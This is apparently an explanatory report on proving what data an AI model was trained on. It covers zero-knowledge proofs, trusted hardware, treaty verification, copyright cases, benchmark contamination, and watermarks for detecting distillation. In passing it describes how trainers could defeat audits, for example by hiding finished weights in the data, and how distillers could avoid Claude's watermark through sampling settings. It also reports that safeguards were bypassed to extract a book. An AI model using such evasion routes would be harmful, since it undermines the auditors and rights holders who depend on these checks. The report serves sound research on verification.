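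The table shows what current systems can prove and how long it takes.

| Calculation | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA fine-tuning step (VeriLoRA) | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| One LoRA fine-tuning step, with rules on the data | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
| The loss on text chosen by an auditor | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds |
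| The loss on text chosen by an auditor | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |
| One step of linear or logistic regression | Up to 23 input features | About 3 seconds |

VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a step as to carry it out. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours on one GPU. The faster system in the second row, from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), uses two to four GPUs and combines the proofs for individual steps into one that a verifier can check in less than 0.2 seconds.

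The LoRA proofs cover only the data used for fine-tuning. A company could prove that it fine-tuned a model on licensed medical records even if the original model had been trained on pirated books.

The figures for the auditor's text come from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which avoids most of the computation by not proving the weight updates. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. This can confirm that the model performs as claimed, but not which data it was trained on.

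*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) comes closest to meeting a data owner's needs, though only for very simple models. A bank suspects that a financial technology company has trained on its customer records, but can't reveal those records to prove it. Both sides commit to their data before training. The company then proves that it trained correctly, and an auditor checks each of the company's training records against the bank's without seeing either. The protocol still has a gap because it uses two kinds of commitment to the training data without proving that they refer to the same data.

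The order of events in an audit matters because a trainer who sees the audit data first can prepare a model or dataset to pass that particular audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) finds that most earlier protocols for certifying models either don't say when the trainer sees the audit data or assume that the trainer's model or training data can be trusted. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a protocol in which the trainer must first commit to the dataset and weights and prove that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the committed data.

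Proving every training step is still impractical for the largest models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites an estimate that doing so would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and proposes proving only randomly chosen steps. The trainer would commit to the dataset, starting weights and model design before training, and publish hashes of intermediate results during it. A separate device would record hashes of the traffic between computers, to stop the trainer from inventing a training run.

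The design would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Most of the increase would come from making the chips produce exactly the same result each time. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs, and nobody has measured any of these costs on a complete system. A working prototype would take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models rely on both.

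### Attested hardware

Trusted hardware is a faster alternative. Some chips can run a program in a protected area, keep its data secret from the machine's owner, and sign a statement identifying the program. A trainer could use such a chip to show that approved code had read a committed dataset and produced the final weights. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that recent AI chips such as NVIDIA's H100 already have this feature. They consider zero-knowledge proofs impractical at scale.

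The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the protected area. Harack and colleagues warn that someone with physical access to the machine might extract secrets or change how it behaves, and a trainer usually has such access to its own machines. They suggest monitoring the hardware or sealing it in tamper-resistant enclosures. Chips designed for verification could offer stronger protection, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect these to take six to ten years to develop and install.

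A signed statement also covers only what happened on that chip. If the approved program starts from existing weights, the verifier needs separate evidence of how the trainer produced them.

### Checking training data under international agreements

Governments considering AI treaties face the same problems with a more powerful opponent, because a state could control the trainer, the data centre and perhaps the chip manufacturer. Harack and colleagues discuss rules banning certain training data, such as material that could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. They conclude that states couldn't reliably verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after about five years of serious effort.

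Most proposals rely on repeating part of the training. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a verifier could check practically every property of a training run, including its data, by doing this in a data centre that both sides trust. The chips could also occasionally save hashes of the weights, giving the verifier checkpoints that the trainer hadn't selected. The report estimates that this will be feasible in one to five years.

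*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to cheat that the tests on GPT-2 didn't cover. A state could submit "training" code that skips learning and copies in finished weights hidden in the data. A verifier who reran a segment of the training would then get exactly the weights the state reported. To prevent this, the verifier could provide the basic structure of the training program and let the trainer fill in only certain parts, so that the weights could change only through ordinary learning.

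The data could also be disguised, for example by encoding biological sequences as something else. Baker and colleagues suggest several checks:

- comparing word frequencies with those of ordinary text
- asking the trainer to show where a random sample of the data came from
- measuring how well an existing model predicts the data
- having an AI model inspect the data for suspicious content

None of these is reliable by itself. For example, a trainer could plant a document on a public website and then show that it came from there. Baker and colleagues also note that researchers have done only limited experiments on the tests for false transcripts. They expect that states could get around most technical checks until there is substantial progress.

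A perfect transcript would still describe only the training that a state had declared. To rule out a secret training run, the verifier would have to account for the state's other AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs so much physical equipment. Baker and colleagues propose measuring the chips' power use and checking that declared work explains nearly all of it. This is difficult because the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to about 90%, and power use isn't a simple measure of the number of useful calculations.

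The verifier also has to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed the check. Chan and colleagues suggest that the data trust give a hash of the approved weights to the company hosting the model, and that the company refuse to run any other weights. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, the trust could only compare the deployed model's answers with those of the approved model. Harack and colleagues say that making small changes to a model takes little computing power, so once many people have copies of the weights, it is nearly impossible to monitor all further training.

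## Proving use when the trainer does not cooperate

A company accused of using data without permission has little reason to hand over a training transcript. The accuser has only the finished model, whatever the company has published about its data, and whatever a court or regulator can force it to disclose. Copyright holders, makers of AI benchmarks, and AI companies that suspect rivals of copying their models have all tried to prove use with this limited evidence.

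### How claimants have shown use in court

In the major copyright cases of 2025, claimants mostly relied on the trainers' own records and admissions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, records from the lawsuit showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The list of works came from Anthropic's downloads, so nobody had to test a model for traces of a particular book.

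In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta did not dispute that it had trained on the authors' books. The authors would otherwise have found this hard to prove from the output of Meta's Llama models, because even with prompts designed to make the models reproduce the books, experts got no more than about 50 words from any one book.

Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, trained its search tool on questions that a contractor's lawyers wrote with the help of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judge compared the questions with the headnotes and with the court opinions they summarized. The judge treated a question that looked more like the headnote than the opinion as strong evidence of copying, and found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The opinion served as the non-member record in a membership test, because it indicated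 what the question might have looked like without the headnote. An appeals court has since ruled against Ross too, though it stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The English High Court considered visible watermarks in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025. Some pictures from early versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator contained distorted copies of Getty's watermark, which the court treated as a limited infringement of Getty's trademarks. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

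None of these cases depended on a secret random mark, and in the largest current case the main dispute is about the law. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the key issue in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft is whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. In September 2026, the parties asked the judge to decide this without a trial. US courts had not settled the question by early November, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight more AI copyright lawsuits in November alone.

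### Verbatim output

When a claimant has no records, the most persuasive evidence is model output that reproduces the work. The New York Times attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word to its 2023 complaint against OpenAI. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over nine well-known German songs, whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

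Zhang and colleagues reject ordinary membership inference as a training data proof, but they accept this kind of evidence as sound because a model would almost never produce a long passage word for word without having trained on it. Suppose a model that has never seen an article gives each correct next token a probability of 1/4 on average. The chance that it continues the article correctly for 50 tokens is then $4^{-50}$, or about $10^{-30}$. The chance of at least one success in 100,000 attempts is still only about $10^{-25}$.

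This estimate depends on how predictable the passage is. With an average probability of 0.9 per token, as in a standard legal notice, the chance of 50 correct tokens is about 0.5%, and at least one of 100,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The claimant also has to leave the passage out of the prompt and disclose how many attempts failed. A famous passage may have reached the model through quotations, so the model's ability to recite it doesn't show that the trainer used the claimant's copy.

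Recitation also varies greatly between models and works. In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported recovering 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Most books are much less famous than Harry Potter. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point to research showing that being in the training data is often neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to produce a given text. As the Llama result shows, failing to extract a book is weak evidence that the trainer left it out.

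### Disclosure duties and presumptions of use

Disclosure rules could make some of this testing unnecessary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, they list their main datasets and the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the duty.

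A large newspaper may find its domain in such a summary, but a small one probably won't, and the template doesn't require trainers to list individual articles. The burden of proof also stays with the publisher. A California law in force since January 2026 likewise requires only a general description of the datasets.

Other proposals would shift the burden of proof to AI developers. Under a bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025, if some evidence made it plausible that an AI provider had used a protected work, the provider would have to prove that it hadn't. In the United States, the TRAIN Act, reintroduced in 2025, would let copyright holders subpoena training records. A developer that didn't comply would be presumed to have copied the work.

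Under a rule like the French one, a planted mark would only have to make use plausible, and a modest *p*-value might be enough for that. The trainer, who has the records, would then have to rebut the claim. The threshold still matters, because if 1,000 publishers each tested a model trained on none of their data at a threshold of *p* = 0.05, about 50 would get a positive result, and the trainer would have to rebut every one. Rebutting them is much easier for a trainer who kept a complete, searchable record of its data.

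### Contaminated benchmarks

AI developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model that has trained on the questions gets a misleadingly high score, a problem called contamination. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks, includes the same long random identifier in every file, with a request that developers filter out any document containing it.

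The filter didn't always work. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data and left the benchmark out of its reported results. In 2024, users got both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a base version of GPT-4 to reproduce the identifier.

A model couldn't produce such a long random string by chance, so reproducing it is nearly conclusive evidence that the model trained on the string, but much weaker evidence that it trained on the questions. People repeat the string in papers, code and forum posts about contamination, so a model can learn it without seeing any of the questions. A model can also train on the questions without seeing the string, because someone may copy the questions to a website without it, or the trainer may delete it.

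A private random mark avoids the first problem because nobody has a reason to discuss it. But an honest developer can't filter out a mark it doesn't know about. A benchmark could use both a public string to help developers exclude the files and a private mark to check whether they did.

Two projects from 2025 hide the private mark in the wording of the questions. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander and colleagues had a language model rewrite benchmark questions with a green-list watermark, then trained billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens that included the rewritten questions. When contamination raised a model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 5 percentage points, the test gave a *p*-value of about 0.001. The test could therefore detect contamination at roughly the level where it begins to distort comparisons between models.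 However, the *p*-value comes from a formula, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that such formulas can fail.

STAMP, a method by Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, rewrites each benchmark question several times, using a different watermark key for each version. The benchmark's owner publishes one version of each question and keeps the others private, then checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones. STAMP detected four benchmarks that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. The comparison is fair if the owner chooses at random which version to publish, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

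### Training on another model's answers

An AI company can also be the victim. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. Anthropic identified the developers through network addresses, account metadata and similar clues, which show who collected the answers but not what they did with them.

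A watermark in a model's answers might show that another model was trained on them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that new Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, the watermark that TRACE also uses. Anthropic gave compliance with the EU AI Act as the reason and did not mention detecting training on Claude's answers. It later estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new defences against copying cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. These defences restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

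Meta's researchers present *TextSeal* partly as a way to detect unauthorised distillation. In their experiments, they trained a student model with 3 billion parameters on 2,352 watermarked answers. Using those answers and the student's next-token predictions, they got a *p*-value of $3.7\times10^{-110}$ in the best case. A company that had kept the answers it sent to fraudulent accounts could run the same test on any model whose weights a competitor releases.

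If the competitor offers only a text service, the test is harder. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, also from Meta, propose a method that needs only the suspect's answers:

1. The verifier has the original model answer 512 questions with its real watermark key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys.
2. For each key, a small unmarked model calculates how its weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. The verifier does the same for the suspect's answers.
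3. The verifier removes the changes that answers from ordinary, unmarked models also produce, since these reflect the subject matter and not the watermark.
4. The verifier measures how closely the suspect's remaining change matches each key's, and ranks the real key among the decoys.

The real key's rank gives the *p*-value, which can't be lower than 0.001 with 999 decoys. The next table shows how often the method detected students at that level, with results from an earlier token-counting test in brackets. The column headings give the number of preceding tokens the watermark uses to choose each new one.

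| Experiment | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 kinds of student, TextSeal watermark | 79% (29%) | 66% (12%) | 45% (1%) |
| One kind of student, SynthID watermark | 100% (8%) | 98% (0%) | 78% (4%) |
| One kind of student, less varied teacher answers | 99% (2%) | 40% (1%) | 22% (0%) |
| Students trained on mathematics, tested on code | 0% (4%) | 0% (2%) | 0% (0%) |

The SynthID row is encouraging for Anthropic, but its settings are secret, and detection gets harder as the watermark uses more preceding tokens. The students also trained only on marked answers, and with a three-token watermark, the method did no better than chance when 10% or less of the answers were marked. Further training on unmarked reasoning text made the signal almost undetectable by the method, even with a one-token watermark. A test that used the original answers and the students' weights still detected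 82% of those students at a false positive rate of 1%.

A positive result shows that the suspect trained on text written with the key, but not how it got the text. Claude's users publish its answers, so a company that never had a Claude account could pick up marked text from the web. Such a company has some protection, because a few marked pages in a large training set probably wouldn't trigger the test.

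Only the holder of the key can run any of these tests. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried the easier task of checking from outside whether Claude's text carries a watermark at all. A published test found no watermark in ten configurations of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. One possible reason is that a watermark may skip word sequences that already appear in the prompt, which are the ones the test examines. A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable 5.1's word choices and almost none in two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. But Fable 5.1 refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals depended on the wording being tested, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set beforehand. An unmarked open model also showed a shift of about the same size.

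In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that mark their text and offered a detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations. The detector checks whether Claude may have processed a text, not whether another model learned from Claude. The page warns that six of the older models may not mark their text reliably if the user changes certain sampling settings, so a distiller could avoid some of the marking by changing those settings.

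Developers may also choose weaker watermarks because some users object to text that others can trace. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) proposes a watermark that reveals how common AI text is in a large collection but almost nothing about any single text. It hashes each complete answer to label it "green" or "red", and makes green answers slightly more likely. The paper doesn't test distillation, but a student model trained on the answers would probably inherit very little of the watermark, because they have no recurring preference for particular words that it could learn.

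### From marking to claim

A publisher has to build its own evidence, and most commercial services will give it only text. Suppose a newspaper plans to publish 400 articles. For one unremarkable sentence in each article, an editor writes four versions with the same meaning. The newspaper registers a timestamped hash of all the versions and of its test plan. It then uses a later public random draw to choose which version of each sentence to publish, and keeps the other three private.

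A year later, a company releases a new model. An independent expert shows the model each article up to the chosen sentence, lists the four versions in random order and asks which one comes next. The expert turns off web search so the model can't look up the article. Refusals count as wrong answers, so they can't create a false positive, but they can cause the test to miss real use of the articles.

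If the model is independent of the draw, it has at most a one in four chance of picking the published version, however much it prefers some wordings to others. Chance therefore gives about 100 correct answers. Suppose the model gets 130 right:

$$p = \sum_{j=130}^{400}\binom{400}{j}\left(\tfrac14\right)^j\left(\tfrac34\right)^{400-j} \approx 0.0005$$

If the newspaper had tested three companies' models, it would need to multiply the *p*-value by three. The probability that the company is innocent also depends on other evidence, such as whether the company's crawler appears in the newspaper's server logs, so it isn't the same as the *p*-value.

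If a model remembered 40 of the 400 sentences and guessed the rest, it would get about 130 right, because a quarter of its 360 guesses would be correct. But if it remembered only eight, the newspaper would have about a 5% chance of getting a *p*-value below 0.01. Most articles appear in training data only a few times, so a model may remember few of their sentences, and the test could easily miss real use.

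The 130 correct answers show that text with the published wording influenced the model. They don't show which articles the company used, since about 90 of them would be lucky guesses. The company may also have got the text from a partner site, a public dataset or another model's answers, and some of these sources may have had a licence. The newspaper's best use of the result is probably to persuade a court to order disclosure of the training data, because a search could then identify the articles and their sources.

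Even a full list of the training data would not settle the legal questions. In the United States, the company could still argue fair use. In the EU, the law allows some text and data mining unless the publisher has opted out. Showing harm would take separate evidence, such as lost subscriptions or licensing fees. In the *Kadrey* case, nobody disputed that Meta had trained on the authors' books, but Meta still won on fair use, largely because the authors hadn't shown that the training damaged the market for their work.
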